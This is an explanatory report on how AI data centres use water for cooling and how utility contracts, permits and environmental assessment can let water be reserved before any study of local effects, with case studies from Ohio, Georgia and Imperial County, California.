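# Data-centre water approvals, environmental assessment and the argument from AI urgency

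## How data centres use water and which approvals they need

A data centre can hold a reserved water supply and building permits before anyone has studied how its water use will affect the surrounding area. Data centres are buildings that house large computer systems. The spread of artificial intelligence (AI) has made them larger and more numerous. Their computers turn electricity into heat, so many of them need water for cooling. A company that wants to build one usually has to go to a water utility, a local planning body and one or more environmental agencies. Each makes its own decision, often at a different time and with different information. Critics say officials now grant the early approvals too quickly because of urgency about AI. Some supporters of the projects accept that there is urgency and think it justifies the speed. Both sides use terms, such as "closed-loop" and "water permit",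 that can mean several different things.

### Two stages of cooling

*Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of data centres and US public water systems, describes how heat leaves a data centre in two stages. First, air or liquid carries heat from the servers to a heat exchanger. The dense racks of processors that run AI often need liquid, which circulates through sealed pipes and returns to the servers cooled. This stage uses no water apart from the initial fill and rare top-ups.

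In the second stage, the operator can use dry or evaporative cooling to move the heat from the building to the outside air. Dry cooling blows outdoor air over the pipes, which uses almost no water on site but more electricity than evaporative cooling. Some evaporative systems use a cooling tower, where part of the water evaporates and takes heat with it. Others wet the air to cool it before it enters a dry cooler.

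Dry cooling depends on the weather because the outdoor air must be a few degrees cooler than the cooling loop. Han and colleagues give typical loop temperatures of about 29°C for air-cooled servers and around 40°C for liquid-cooled ones. On a 33°C afternoon, a dry cooler can still cool the 40°C loop, but for the 29°C loop the operator must either evaporate water or run chillers, which are large refrigeration machines that draw a lot of power. Evaporation still works because its limit is the wet-bulb temperature, the lowest that air can reach when water evaporates into it. In dry weather at 33°C, the wet-bulb temperature may be near 20°C, well below either loop. It is closer to the air temperature in humid weather, and the two are equal at 100% humidity.

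Liquid cooling therefore reduces the number of days on which a site needs water, but not always to zero. Roughly a fifth or more of the heat in a liquid-cooled AI rack still leaves by air, at a lower temperature than the heat carried by the liquid, and many sites also house ordinary servers. Even where dry coolers would be enough, a site may use water to wet the air so that the fans can run slower when electricity is scarcest.

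A "closed-loop" site can still evaporate water on hot days, because the phrase often describes only the first stage of cooling. Meta (2026) describes the campus it is building in Lebanon, Indiana, as a closed-loop, liquid-cooled design that will use "zero water for a majority of the year". Han and colleagues note that the site has an allocation of up to 8 million gallons a day for the hottest days.

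Other sites with the same label evaporate no water. In *Closed-loop cooling in Oracle AI data centers* (2026), Travis Grizzel, an architect at Oracle, compares the company's newest design to a car's cooling system. He writes that sealed liquid picks up heat at the processors, fans push outdoor air across radiator-like coils, and the only daily water use is that of an ordinary office. Meta's *Advancing Water Stewardship in Our Data Center Communities* (2025) similarly describes sites with dry coolers, where water is used for toilets, cleaning and fire protection. Both accounts come from the owners and partly concern sites that have not yet opened, so a meter reading from a hot day would be better evidence.

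Official documents also classify the same cooling tower differently. *Water Use Terminology*, a glossary from the US Geological Survey, which compiles the country's water statistics, defines a closed-loop system as one that cools its water and reuses it, and counts cooling towers as closed-loop. *Data Centers and Water* (2026), written by the Congressional Research Service for members of Congress, uses "open-loop" for evaporative cooling, which includes cooling towers. A resident who wants to know about water would learn more from asking what the second stage does on the hottest day of the year than from the label.

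### Measuring the water

Withdrawal is the water a user takes from a river, aquifer or utility, whether or not it later goes back. Consumption is the part that does not go back, mostly because it evaporates. A cooling tower withdraws more than it consumes because evaporation leaves minerals behind. The operator recirculates the water until the minerals reach a limit, then drains some of it, usually to the sewer, and tops up with fresh water. The drained water, called blowdown, counts towards withdrawal but not consumption. Han and colleagues estimate from company reports and site records that data centres consume 70 to 90% of what they withdraw. The USGS does not count used water piped into a different river basin as consumed, even though the first river has lost it.

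Companies usually report how thirsty their cooling is as water usage effectiveness (WUE):

WUE = litres of water consumed on site ÷ kilowatt-hours of electricity used by the computers

A lower WUE means less water used per kilowatt-hour. Han and colleagues collected 2024 figures for twelve operators, whose WUE ranged from 0.06 to 1.36 litres per kilowatt-hour. These figures are annual averages, often for a whole fleet of sites, so they can hide a week of very high water use in August.

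The peaking factor is a site's highest daily water use divided by its average daily use. Cooling towers evaporate water for much of the year, and estimates of their peaking factor are a little above 2. A site that relies on dry coolers and adds water only in hot weather may evaporate water for just 5 to 15% of the year, so its annual use is much lower but its peak daily use is still heavy. For one data centre of this kind in Iowa, Han and colleagues found from the water utility's financial reports that the peak month was 4.3 times the average month. Because operators rarely disclose daily peaks, they multiplied this by 1.5, a standard engineering allowance for the difference between a peak month and a peak day, to estimate a peaking factor of about 6.5. Cold climates raise the factor further. One Wisconsin project requested 700,000 gallons for its peak day against a daily average of about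 23,000, a peaking factor of about 30.

For example, computers that draw 100 megawatts around the clock use 2.4 million kilowatt-hours a day. At a WUE of 0.15, which is typical of operators that mix dry coolers with some evaporation, the site consumes 360,000 litres on an average day. If three-quarters of the water it withdraws evaporates, it withdraws 480,000 litres. With a peaking factor of 6.5, it withdraws about 3.1 million litres, or 0.8 million gallons, on the hottest day. US utilities measure daily demand in million gallons per day (MGD), and 1 MGD is about 3.8 million litres. Han and colleagues round a similar calculation up to 1 MGD for planning purposes, and give a range of 0.5 to 2.5 MGD across cooling designs, excluding extreme climates. A developer can therefore accurately quote a small annual figure for a site whose peak daily demand is large enough to worry a utility.

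Data centres also use water off site, through the power stations that supply them, which consume water for cooling, and the factories that make their chips. *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* (Akinade, Amanambu and colleagues, 2026) treats on-site use, electricity generation and chip manufacturing as three separate burdens. According to International Energy Agency estimates cited in the University of Illinois' *Data Center Expansion in Virginia*, electricity generation accounts for about two-thirds of the water that data centres consume worldwide, and on-site cooling for about a quarter. This split matters much more for the global footprint than for a neighbouring town. The power station may be on another river, and most of the water it uses was not drinkable to begin with, whereas most data centres in the United States take treated water from the same mains as their neighbours.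 Switching to dry cooling reduces demand on those mains but uses more electricity, which moves part of the water use to wherever that electricity is generated.

### Six decisions, several called a "water permit"

Few of the bodies that decide on a data centre consider all of its water use. The table sets out the main decisions in the United States, except for the last row, which covers European practice. Details vary by state and country.

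| Approval | Who decides | What they ask | Does the public get a say? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water service agreement | The water utility or the municipality that runs it | Can the system supply this much, and on what terms? | Often little. Elected officials may vote on it in an open meeting, but the contract can keep volumes and prices confidential |
| Withdrawal permit | A state or local water authority | May this user take water directly from this river, lake or aquifer? | Depends on the state; some withdrawals need no permit |
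| Zoning or planning consent | The local council or planning board | Is this use acceptable on this land? | Usually, at a hearing or in writing, unless the rules already allow the use |
| Wetlands permit (section 404 of the Clean Water Act) | The US Army Corps of Engineers, or the state in a few places | May the builder fill these streams or wetlands? | Yes for an individual permit; not project by project under a general one |
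| Wastewater discharge permit | The sewage works for discharges to the sewer; the state or the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for discharges to a river | Can the works or the river take this effluent? | Usually for a river discharge, rarely for a sewer connection |
| Environmental impact assessment | The authority that will grant or refuse consent | What significant effects is the project likely to have, and can the developer avoid them? | Yes, before the decision |

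The first two rows are alternatives for most sites. According to the Congressional Research Service, a data centre on mains water relies on its utility to hold the water rights, and connecting to an existing system may take fewer steps and less time than drilling wells or building a river intake. But the state considers the effect on the river or aquifer, if at all, when the utility obtains those rights, which may have happened decades before anyone proposed a data centre.

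The wetlands permit allows a builder to put soil or rock into protected water, but it does not guarantee the project a water supply. The discharge permit covers the wastewater that leaves the site, and even a sealed cooling loop produces some. Before a loop goes into service, contractors clean and flush the pipes with chemicals, which sends water and metals to the sewage works in short, heavy bursts. They may do this again with each new phase of building. The EPA has set no national discharge limits specific to data centres, so local sewage managers and state permit writers have to work out their own.

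A headline saying that a project "has its water permit" could therefore mean that a city has promised it capacity, that a state will let it pump an aquifer, that the Army Corps will let it fill part of a marsh, or that the sewage works will accept its blowdown. Only the first two determine how much water it may take. Building permits are separate and confirm that the planned structure meets construction rules. No single dedicated permit covers all these questions. Akinade and colleagues found that, as of 2025, no jurisdiction had created a water-permit category for data centres, and that authorities assess each project separately even where several draw on the same source.

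### What an environmental impact assessment does

The last row of the table is the environmental impact assessment (EIA), a formal study meant to cover all of a project's likely significant effects. The deciding authority must consider it before giving consent, but it is not a permit. An authority can approve a project whose assessment predicts serious harm, so long as it has taken the findings into account and given its reasons.

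The European Union's *Directive 2011/92/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014) sets out the assessment procedure. The developer writes a report on the project, its likely significant effects, the measures that would avoid or reduce them, and the reasonable alternatives it studied, with a summary for lay readers. The assessment must cover water, along with health, wildlife, soil, air and climate. The authority consults other public bodies and gives the public at least 30 days to comment on the report. It then examines all this material, reaches a reasoned conclusion and includes it in its decision. For a data centre, a good report would give the water withdrawal on the hottest day as well as the annual total, and would compare evaporative with dry cooling at that site.

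Most projects never reach a full assessment because of screening, the early decision on whether a project needs one. The directive contains one list of projects that always need an EIA and a second list for which national authorities decide, case by case or by thresholds such as size. In a case-by-case screening, the developer supplies the information and may describe design features that would prevent significant harm, so a promise about cooling can count in a project's favour before anyone has tested it in a full assessment. The authority normally has up to 90 days to decide and must publish its main reasons, even when it decides that no assessment is needed.

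The Office for Environmental Protection, England's environmental watchdog, reports that fewer than one in a thousand planning applications in England in the year to March 2023 came with an environmental statement (the English name for the developer's report). Most of the rest were presumably small projects such as house extensions, so the figure does not measure how often large industrial sites avoid assessment. It does mean that planning consent without an EIA is normal and is not by itself a sign that an official has skipped a step.

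When a project does need an assessment, the assessment is meant to come before consent. The Court of Justice of the European Union describes the system as preventive, meaning that authorities should stop harm at its source rather than try to counteract it afterwards. Under the directive, the public must be able to comment while "all options are open" to the authority. Before consent, an authority can refuse the site or insist on dry cooling. Once a company has bought the land, ordered its cooling towers and paid for a water main, either option would be very expensive, and a study done then will mostly suggest adjustments. Governments may exempt projects whose sole purpose is defence or the response to a civil emergency. In exceptional cases they may also exempt a specific project if the procedure would defeat the project's purpose, but they must then consider another form of assessment and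 publish their reasons.

In the United States, the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires environmental review of certain federal decisions, and the California Environmental Quality Act (CEQA) does the same for state and local decisions in California. A private project that needs no such decision may get no review under either law.

European law also leaves a gap early in the process, because a utility can sign a contract reserving water for a project before the planning authority has begun to screen it. The law requires any necessary assessment to come before "development consent", which the directive defines as the decision that entitles a developer to proceed with the project, and a contract to reserve water does not ordinarily entitle anyone to build.

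## How a data centre is promised its water

In the United States, a utility usually promises water to a data centre through a water service agreement, a contract that reserves water capacity, and often sewer capacity, for a customer. The utility may be a city department or a regional authority, and it may start talking to the developer months or years before any hearing on the buildings. Its engineers check whether the treatment plant and mains can carry the extra load. They seldom discuss the effect on the river or aquifer that supplies the water.

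### The enquiry

Developers usually make first contact in private. Amazon's proposal for a $4 billion campus in Wilmington, a small city in south-west Ohio, is better documented than most, largely by the county's economic development agency, the Clinton County Port Authority. The agency's *Data Center FAQs* (2026) sets out the case for secrecy. Site visits, property reviews and utility studies can begin long before a public vote. Companies compare many places at once, and if a site becomes known too early, land prices may rise or a rival county may improve its offer. Companies often rule out communities that cannot keep a proposal quiet. Agencies therefore sign non-disclosure agreements (NDAs), which commonly cover the company's name, the location, the size of the investment and the number of jobs.

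The agency adds that NDAs do not prevent public oversight of zoning, incentives or infrastructure, and only delay disclosure until the company has finalised its plans. The point about land prices is hard to fault while a company is still buying land. The delay is harder to defend for water, because residents who first hear of the project when the plans are final have missed the point at which changing the cooling would have cost least.

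In Trenton, another Ohio city, officials agreed in spring 2024 to sell farmland in an industrial park to Prologis, a developer that is preparing the site for an Amazon data centre of nearly 1 million square feet. Most residents found out only when the sale closed in autumn 2025, according to *Backdoor deal or business as usual?* (2026), a report by the Ohio public radio station WYSU. Many came to a council meeting that November to ask about the project and raise worries, including water use and noise.

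The local television station WLIO reported that the city council in Lima, also in Ohio, voted 6–2 to go ahead with selling water to a data centre in American Township known as Project BOSC. At the time of the vote, NDAs still kept the company's name from the public. The mayor said the company expected to use 5 million gallons of water a day under a 20-year agreement.

WSOC-TV's *Amazon ends data center NDAs with government agencies* (2026) reported on 2 October that Amazon Web Services, the company's cloud-computing arm, would no longer use NDAs with government agencies on data-centre projects. The commitment covers only Amazon, and a company can keep a figure private without an NDA. When Wilmington's service director asked about cooling, noise and pollution at a planning meeting in January 2026, Amazon's side answered some questions with "That's all proprietary information", according to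 WYSU's *Wilmington planning commission tables vote on $4B Amazon data center* (2026). The development agency had published a month earlier that the project would use direct evaporative cooling, in which fans draw outdoor air through wet pads and into the server halls.

### The capacity check

Once the utility has a demand figure, its engineers compare it with available capacity, which is what the utility can still promise to new customers after existing use and commitments. They use demand on the peak day for this comparison.

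The table shows the calculation for computers that draw 100 megawatts around the clock at two sites, one that evaporates water mainly in hot weather and one that runs cooling towers for most of the year. Both columns use Han and colleagues' estimate that US data centres evaporate, on average, three-quarters of the water they withdraw.

| Step | Evaporation mainly in hot weather | Cooling towers for most of the year |
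|---|---|---|
| Electricity used by the computers | 2.4 million kWh a day | 2.4 million kWh a day |
| WUE | 0.38 litres per kWh | 1.0 litre per kWh |
| Average consumption | 0.24 MGD | 0.63 MGD |
| Average withdrawal (consumption ÷ 0.75) | 0.32 MGD | 0.85 MGD |
| Peaking factor | 6 | 2 |
| Withdrawal on the peak day | 1.9 MGD | 1.7 MGD |

The first site uses well under half as much water over the year, yet it needs slightly more of the treatment plant's capacity. The inputs are round numbers, and the result is proportional to each. At a peaking factor of 10, which some sites exceed, the first site would need 3.2 MGD.

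The 1.9 MGD that the first site in the table would need is a lot for a small city. Wilmington's treatment plant has a permit for 4 MGD and produces 2.2 to 2.8 MGD on average, according to the Clinton County Port Authority, which describes this as more than enough capacity to take on Amazon's campus. That leaves 1.2 to 1.8 MGD on an average day, slightly less than the first site would need. The agency also states that the city has never used half of the 7 MGD it buys from a state reservoir, even at its peak. If past peaks came anywhere near half, which is 3.5 MGD, the plant had only about 0.5 MGD to spare on those days. The campus may need much less than the first site. The agency promises that it will not be the city's largest water user but gives no volume, and without a peak-day volume nobody outside the talks can check whether the plant has enough capacity.

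Larger systems can run short too. Loudoun Water serves more than 300,000 people and dozens of data centres in Northern Virginia, and Han and colleagues calculate that the utility might not meet demand if every data centre there used evaporative cooling in summer. In Newton County, Georgia, granting a single request for 6 million gallons a day could have used up the whole surplus.

Akinade and colleagues turn the capacity check into an index by dividing the water that a data centre evaporates on its peak day by the most that its host utility can deliver in a day. Across ten US sites, the index ranged from 0.2% to 134%. Above 100%, the utility could not supply the cooling even if it cut off every other customer. The first site in the table would score about 36% if it were served by a plant the size of Wilmington's. The wide range is a good reason to distrust any general claim that data centres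 do, or do not, strain public water systems.

### The vote and the contract

In a city-owned system, the contract usually goes to the elected council, often as one of several deals with the same developer, and the order of those deals matters. The Daily Herald reported that the council in Batavia, Illinois, approved an agreement giving a 20-megawatt data centre access to electricity, but moved water to a separate contract because the volume would vary greatly with the type of cooling. The project will go to design review, where officials look at the construction plans, only after the council approves the water contract. The city will therefore settle the volume of water before it reviews the building. The electricity deal takes effect only if the council also approves the water contract, which gives the city some protection.

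Some of these contracts are very specific. The August 2023 draft of the *Water and Sewer Service Agreement* between Amazon and Hermiston, a city in eastern Oregon, required the city to deliver 1,400 gallons a minute of temporary cooling water to one campus. The draft, marked "Amazon Confidential", set the pressure at 50 pounds per square inch and the delivery date six weeks away. If that flow ran all day, it would total about 2 MGD. A household can open a tap, but its utility has not promised it a given flow on a given date.

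Some utilities charge customers for reserving capacity as well as for the water itself, because nobody else can use the reserved capacity. In Wilmington, Amazon would pay the published rates plus a water reservation fee "regardless of how much water it consumes", according to Clinton County Port Authority's *Proposed Investment by Amazon Data Services, Inc* (2025), a set of slides shown to the city council.

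Hermiston went further in a 25-year deal with Amazon. Hermiston Herald's *Hermiston makes water service deal with Amazon* quotes an official, Morgan, as saying that the company would pay for at least 100 million gallons a year more than it uses. The city guarantees 105 million gallons, apparently per year. It will treat the extra water between October and March, when its share of the regional system's capacity is idle, and store it underground through a well. Over the life of the deal, it expects to store 3 billion gallons beyond what Amazon needs for cooling. These are the city's forecasts, and they depend on the well performing for 25 years. Still, the arrangement suits the problem because it uses spare winter capacity to meet summer demand.

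A contract or a planning condition can also limit how much water the customer takes. In Stafford County, Virginia, an Amazon project had an allowance of 217,000 gallons of drinking water a day and asked for 113,000 more. Potomac Local reported that the company dropped the request in August 2026, after design work showed that its second building could run within the original allowance once a water reuse system was complete. A $160 million bond and a performance agreement back that system. The allowance seems to have changed the engineering, which is some evidence that developers can use less water when an authority holds them to a limit.

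Utilities can also refuse to supply data centres. Michigan Public (2026) reported in April that the utility serving Ypsilanti Township had barred water service to data centres for 12 months. "Two large data centers could take our capacity just like that," said Brenda Stumbo, the township supervisor, who also sits on the utility's board. She was concerned that this would leave no capacity for new homes and businesses. The utility estimates that its sewage works has 4 to 5 MGD to spare, while a planned University of Michigan data centre in the township would use up to 0.5 MGD. Two projects of that size would leave most of the spare capacity free, but two the size of Lima's would not. Since the utility's last wastewater master plan also dates from 2018, a year's pause to update it is reasonable.

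### Who pays for the pipes

If the water system lacks capacity, the developer often pays to enlarge it. Han and colleagues note that state laws often require large users to pay a proportionate share of the cost. The sums vary widely. Lima's unnamed company agreed to invest $13.7 million in water infrastructure, and a technology company in Louisiana has committed up to $400 million.

This protects existing customers from higher bills, as intended. It also gives a utility a financial reason to approve a data centre, unrelated to the state of its river. Han and colleagues cite estimates that American water and wastewater systems need between $1.3 trillion and $3.4 trillion of investment over the next 20 years. Many small utilities have no other way to raise the money. In Wilmington, Amazon would build 2.5 miles of water main, 3.5 miles of sewer and a million-gallon water tower, at an estimated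 cost of $25 million. The new main would replace one that is failing. The city would struggle to pay for this from its own budget, especially as forecasters expect its population to shrink.

In Port Washington, Wisconsin, a developer requested 1.2 million gallons of water a day (MGD) and paid more than $100 million for the upgrades that followed. The town had less than 2 MGD left in 2024, so the request would have taken at least 60% of what remained. The water's purpose is disputed. Early reports described it as cooling water, but later accounts described it as a supply for fighting fires. Cooling would use far more water over a year, because it runs on every hot day, while a fire supply is almost never used. Engineers must be able to deliver the full flow in either case, but the effect on the source depends on which account is right.

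Even with funding, new water supply can take years to build. Lebanon, Indiana, does not yet have the 8 MGD that it has allocated to Meta's campus. A project to bring 25 MGD of new supply to the surrounding development district, and to treat another 15 MGD of wastewater, will take about six years and cost more than $1 billion, part of it from the state. The cost includes $560 million for the new supply, $350 million for wastewater treatment and $225 million for upgrades to existing infrastructure. Han and colleagues expect the full 8 MGD to be available in 2031, and the data centre may not be able to run at full capacity before then. The city has in effect promised Meta nearly a third of a supply that others are still building. If the project meets an obstacle, such as a drought or a legal challenge, the campus will already be there and need the water.

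### Why a large customer may need no new permit

These steps do not require anyone to study the water source. A utility normally already has a withdrawal permit, water right or purchase contract with room for growth. As long as the utility's total stays within the limit, even a very large new customer may not trigger a new permit or study. Regulators leave that room so that a town does not have to apply again for every housing estate.

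A data centre can use up in a few years the spare capacity that planners expected a town to grow into over decades. It also returns much less of its water than a housing estate does. Han and colleagues estimate that other customers of public systems evaporate only about 12% of what they withdraw. Of every 1 MGD a utility supplies to those customers, about 0.88 MGD comes back, mostly through the sewers, compared with about 0.25 MGD from a typical data centre. A permit that limits only withdrawals does not account for this difference, which reduces the river's flow downstream of the sewage works.

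The decision behind a data centre's water supply can be decades old, as it is in Wilmington. Since the early 1990s, the city has paid the state for 7 million gallons a day (MGD) from Caesar Creek Lake, whether it uses the water or not, and has never been able to sell half of it. The Wilmington News Journal reported that the contract had become a burden because the city had too few partners to share the cost. Amazon is therefore a welcome customer for water that residents already pay for. This is a good argument for the city's finances, but it doesn't address the effect on the lake, and any assessment behind the contract predates the data centre by about three decades.

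Once spare capacity runs out, where the water will come from becomes a question again. In Botetourt County, Virginia, a data-centre project would begin with 2 MGD and could later expand to 8 MGD. According to the county's own record, quoted by Han and colleagues, the expansion would limit the supply available across the regional water authority's service area and "impair economic and other development opportunities" in places that depend on that water. The county also accepted that the expansion would require finding and developing new sources, which brings the authority's long-range planning forward by decades.

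This document is unusually frank, and it is evidence that officials sometimes foresee the local effects. But it records a shortage and does not settle the environmental effects. Nobody can have studied the effects of taking water from the new sources, because nobody has chosen them yet. Finding a source and bringing it into service can take 20 years or more, so the first phase of the data centre may be running long before any such study exists.

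Akinade and colleagues report that further data-centre expansion in The Dalles, Oregon, needs more water from a reservoir on federal land, and so requires a federal environmental review and possibly an act of Congress. Enlarging the reservoir triggers the review, so the same data centres could have connected without that review if the city had already had enough spare water.

### Wilmington's long negotiation

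Critics in Wilmington object mainly to the order of events. In July 2025, the city council added rules for data centres to its zoning code. On 7 August, it annexed the 471-acre site and zoned it light industrial. The tax agreement with Amazon first came before the council on 20 November. A resident, Kelsey Swindler, told the council that the town had annexed and rezoned the land "before we ever knew a project was on the table" (WYSU, 2025). The development agency replies that the land sale was a private transaction and that the council's papers are public.

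The agency's slides from 25 November gave the timetable for what was left. The council would receive the water agreement in December, and the planning commission would review the site plan in 2026. On that schedule, the city would have considered the reservation of water before planners saw the layout of the site, its stormwater ponds or its water treatment building. (The agency has a stake in the result. Amazon would pay it $350,000 towards staff costs and legal fees, and it would receive about 5% of the payments that Amazon makes in place of property tax.)

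In January 2026 the planning commission voted unanimously to delay its decision on the site plan, after staff pointed out that the application lacked several details, including the demand for water service and the effects on local habitat. An engineer working with Amazon told the commissioners that much of what they asked about would come later, with the building permit. By then a residents' group had 3,000 members on Facebook.

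The water contract took longer still. On 26 November 2026, nearly a year after the date on the original timetable, Shakur (2026) reported in *Wilmington weighs 20-year water and sewer deal for Amazon data center* that the city was still considering an agreement to reserve major water and sewer capacity for the campus for 20 years. Amazon would build the infrastructure and the city would own it.

Wilmington partly supports the critics' case. Planners asked for the water figure and held up the project when they did not get it, but their power to do so came from a site-plan review, which checks whether the development complies with the city's code. Nobody in the process was responsible for assessing how the evaporation would affect Caesar Creek.

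### Unbilled water in Fayette County, Georgia

A reservation protects the neighbours only if the utility knows how much water the customer takes, and the utility in Fayette County, south of Atlanta, did not. Quality Technology Services (QTS), a data-centre developer owned by the private equity firm Blackstone, is building a campus of up to 16 buildings on 615 acres there. In 2025, residents of Annelise Park, a subdivision near the site, noticed unusually low water pressure. Skibell (2026) reported in *Georgia residents seethe over 30M gallons of missing water* that the county utility investigated and found two industrial-scale connections feeding the campus. The utility did not know about one of them. The other was not linked to the company's account, so the utility did not bill for it.

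The two connections had supplied more than 29 million gallons, far above the peak limit the company had agreed to during planning. On 15 May 2025, Vanessa Tigert, the director of the county water system, sent QTS a letter with a retroactive charge of $147,474, which the company paid. The letter did not give the period of use, which Tigert later put at about four months. Over that period, the connections supplied an average of roughly 240,000 gallons a day, and the charge was about $5 per thousand gallons. Low pressure had led the utility to the connections, but Skibell reports no finding that they caused it.

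The public learned of this about a year later, when James Clifton, a lawyer running for the county commission, obtained the letter through a records request and posted it on Facebook. Georgia was in drought by then, and the water system had told households to stop watering their lawns.

QTS says the unmetered use happened while the county was switching to smart meters, and that the volume was high because of temporary construction work, such as mixing concrete and controlling dust. It says its closed-loop cooling system consumes no water. Once the campus is running, QTS expects it to use only as much water as four American households, for bathrooms and kitchens.

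The construction explanation is plausible for a site of that size, but the company expects to keep building for another three to five years. The finished campus is forecast to use as much water as four households, or about 1,200 gallons a day at 300 gallons each, and the unbilled flow was about 200 times that. A forecast that covers only the finished campus leaves out years of heavy use, even though water for concrete draws on the same supply as water for cooling.

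The county's account has changed. Tigert blames a procedural mix-up during the move to a cloud-based system, in a department where one person does both inspections and plan reviews. Tigert now thinks staff may have known about the connections but cannot find the inspection report, and said of the letter, "I may have hit 'send' too soon." The claim that someone connected the campus without the utility's knowledge therefore rests on a letter its author doubts, though the volume and the payment are not in dispute.

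The county charged QTS a higher rate meant for construction water but did not fine the company. Gregory Pierce, who directs the Water Resources Group at the University of California, Los Angeles, called that unusual and suggested the utility did not want to upset one of its largest customers. Tigert more or less agreed, saying, "They're our largest customer, and we have to be partners." In April 2026, the city council in Fayetteville, where the campus stands, banned new data centres from every zoning district.

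A careless meter transition could happen with any customer, but the mismatch in scale makes this case relevant to other towns. The county is mostly residential, has few commercial meters and cannot keep staff, yet it took on a customer that could use more water in a month than some of its neighbourhoods. A contractual limit does little there unless someone reads the meter every day and can charge enough to make a breach expensive.

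### Taking water directly from a river or aquifer

A developer can avoid the utility by drilling its own wells or building a river intake, but Han and colleagues find that this is rare. Doing so narrows the choice of sites, and the developer may need to secure water rights and pass a full environmental review, at the risk of being refused after spending heavily. Wilmington will not allow Amazon any wells on the site.

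States scrutinise direct withdrawals to different degrees, and they differ most on groundwater. Minnesota requires a permit from its Department of Natural Resources for anyone who takes more than 10,000 gallons a day, or 1 million gallons a year, from a river, lake or aquifer. Under section 103G.287 of state law, the department may grant a groundwater permit only if it finds that the use is sustainable for future generations, will not harm ecosystems and will not lower the water beyond the reach of public supplies and household wells. The data centre with hot-weather evaporation in the table above would take about thirty times the daily threshold on an average day. Cities need the same permit, so a Minnesota utility that outgrows its allowance has to ask the department for more.

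Texas, by contrast, lets landowners pump the water beneath their land. Its Supreme Court adopted this "rule of capture" in 1904, in a case where a railway's well had dried up a neighbour's, and upheld it in 1999. A neighbour whose well fails generally has no claim unless the landowner acted maliciously, wasted the water or negligently caused the ground to sink. The main check comes from local groundwater conservation districts, which can require permits, set minimum distances between wells and limit pumping. These districts do not cover the whole state, and each sets its own rules. The state owns the water in rivers, however, and a company needs its permission to take any.

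A developer in a Texas county without a groundwater conservation district could therefore face a stricter test if it bought water from the town's utility than if it drilled its own wells. The utility would at least ask for a peak-day figure before agreeing to a connection, but there might be no public body with the power to ask for one for the wells.

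## How planning approval can come before environmental assessment

Planning officials can also approve a data centre before anyone has studied its effects, even in places with demanding environmental laws. They may treat the decision as one that assessment law does not cover, or approve the project in pieces that nobody assesses together. They may decide at screening that the developer's promised measures will prevent serious harm. Or they may grant consent first and settle water issues afterwards. Each of these is lawful in some circumstances, and the court cases are mostly about the limits.

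### Decisions that environmental law does not cover

NEPA applies to "major federal actions", such as a federal permit, grant or lease. In 2023 Congress excluded private projects with little or no federal money, and those whose outcome no federal agency can control. A data centre on private land that takes its water from the town mains often needs nothing from a federal agency. Most states have no similar general law, so in much of the country a developer can legally build a very large site without an environmental assessment.

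When the Army Corps decides whether a builder may fill a stream, it can limit its NEPA review to the parts of the site under its authority. The US Supreme Court gave agencies more room to narrow their reviews in 2025, when it held in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* that the agency approving a railway in Utah did not have to study the oil drilling and refining the line would encourage. The government has also added NEPA exclusions aimed specifically at AI data centres.

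NEPA applies on federal land, though an agency may try to reuse an old study. Solis (2026) reported in *Judge halts data center construction on public land* that the Bureau of Land Management had approved a data centre near Boulder City, Nevada, by relying on the analysis for a solar plant. The bureau justified this by calling the two projects "substantially the same". The Interior Board of Land Appeals, a tribunal that reviews the bureau's decisions, temporarily revoked the authorisation. The comparison was hard to defend because a solar plant supplies electricity and a data centre consumes it.

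In California, CEQA applies to discretionary approvals but exempts ministerial ones, which officials must give if a project meets fixed rules, because an environmental study could not change the decision. In a 2020 case about water wells in Stanislaus County, the California Supreme Court held that an approval is discretionary if the agency has authority to shape the project in response to environmental concerns. The county had classed every well permit as ministerial, although its own rules sometimes left officials to judge how far a well should be from a source of contamination. Under state guidelines, if an approval has both ministerial and discretionary elements, the whole project counts as discretionary.

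### Imperial County, California: the approvals

Imperial County is a farming region in the desert of southern California, and the Colorado River is its only source of fresh water. In September 2024 Sebastian Rucci, a lawyer and developer, set up Imperial Valley Computer Manufacturing to build an AI data centre there. The planned $10 billion complex would cover nearly 1 million square feet and be the largest in the state. It would use 330 megawatts of power and, by Rucci's estimate, 750,000 gallons of water a day.

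*The plan to build a massive data center in Imperial County*, an investigation by San Diego's public broadcaster, KPBS, reports that Rucci chose the site by looking for industrial land where the zoning already allowed data centres, so that officials would have no ground to refuse and no review would follow. "That is not sneaky," he said. "That's just smart." He also claimed a second exemption, under a 2025 state law for "advanced manufacturing" on industrial land.

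Rucci first applied to the city of Imperial. In April 2025, according to the City of Imperial's *Data Center Project Timeline*, its planners wrote that the project might need further environmental evaluation and that the zoning code did not list data centres as a use. They later required an initial study, the short document that opens a CEQA review. Rucci withdrew that August and took a larger version to the county, for nearby land outside the city limits. County planners agreed that it was ministerial. The two authorities could reach different conclusions about similar projects under the same state law because the ministerial test depends on how much judgment each local code leaves to officials.

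Imperial County's planning director signed the first exemption on 3 November 2025. The county's *Notice of Exemption* (2025) covers a grading permit, which allows a builder to level and drain the ground, and describes the work as preparation for a data centre complex. The only reason it gives is that ministerial actions are exempt from review, but whether this approval was ministerial is the point in dispute. The county had approved only the permit application, and it later confirmed in court that it had never issued the permit. The city of Imperial sued on 4 December.

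The next step was to merge five parcels and a road into a single 75-acre site. On 18 December the county's planning commission voted 5–2 in favour, one vote short of the six required, according to Imperial County's (2026) papers for its supervisors. The commissioners then voted 7–0 to wait until the developer had held workshops with the two nearest cities and with residents. Rucci appealed to the county's elected Board of Supervisors the same day.

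The supervisors approved the merger 4–1 on 7 April 2026. KPBS's *Imperial County supervisors clear path for massive data center complex* reported that county planners called this the only step at which the county had discretion over whether the project went ahead. A day later the county filed its exemption notice for the merger, which classes the same decision as ministerial and, as a fallback, as a minor change to land-use limits. The planners' account and the notice seem to conflict, because a ministerial decision involves little or no discretion.

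One of the four supporters, John Hawk, pointed out that the developer still had to find power and water. That meant the county had made its main land-use decision without knowing where the cooling water would come from.

### Imperial County: the search for water

Rucci had promised to use only recycled wastewater. He planned to buy 6 million gallons a day from the cities of Imperial and El Centro, use about an eighth of it, and send the rest to the Salton Sea, a large, shrinking lake nearby. In February 2026 his law firm's website said the project would not touch "a single drop of the Colorado River". But both cities had already withdrawn, Imperial in November 2025 and El Centro in December, according to Western Water's *Data center water fight heads to Imperial County court* (2026), a blog post based on court filings. Both cities said they had never signed an agreement.

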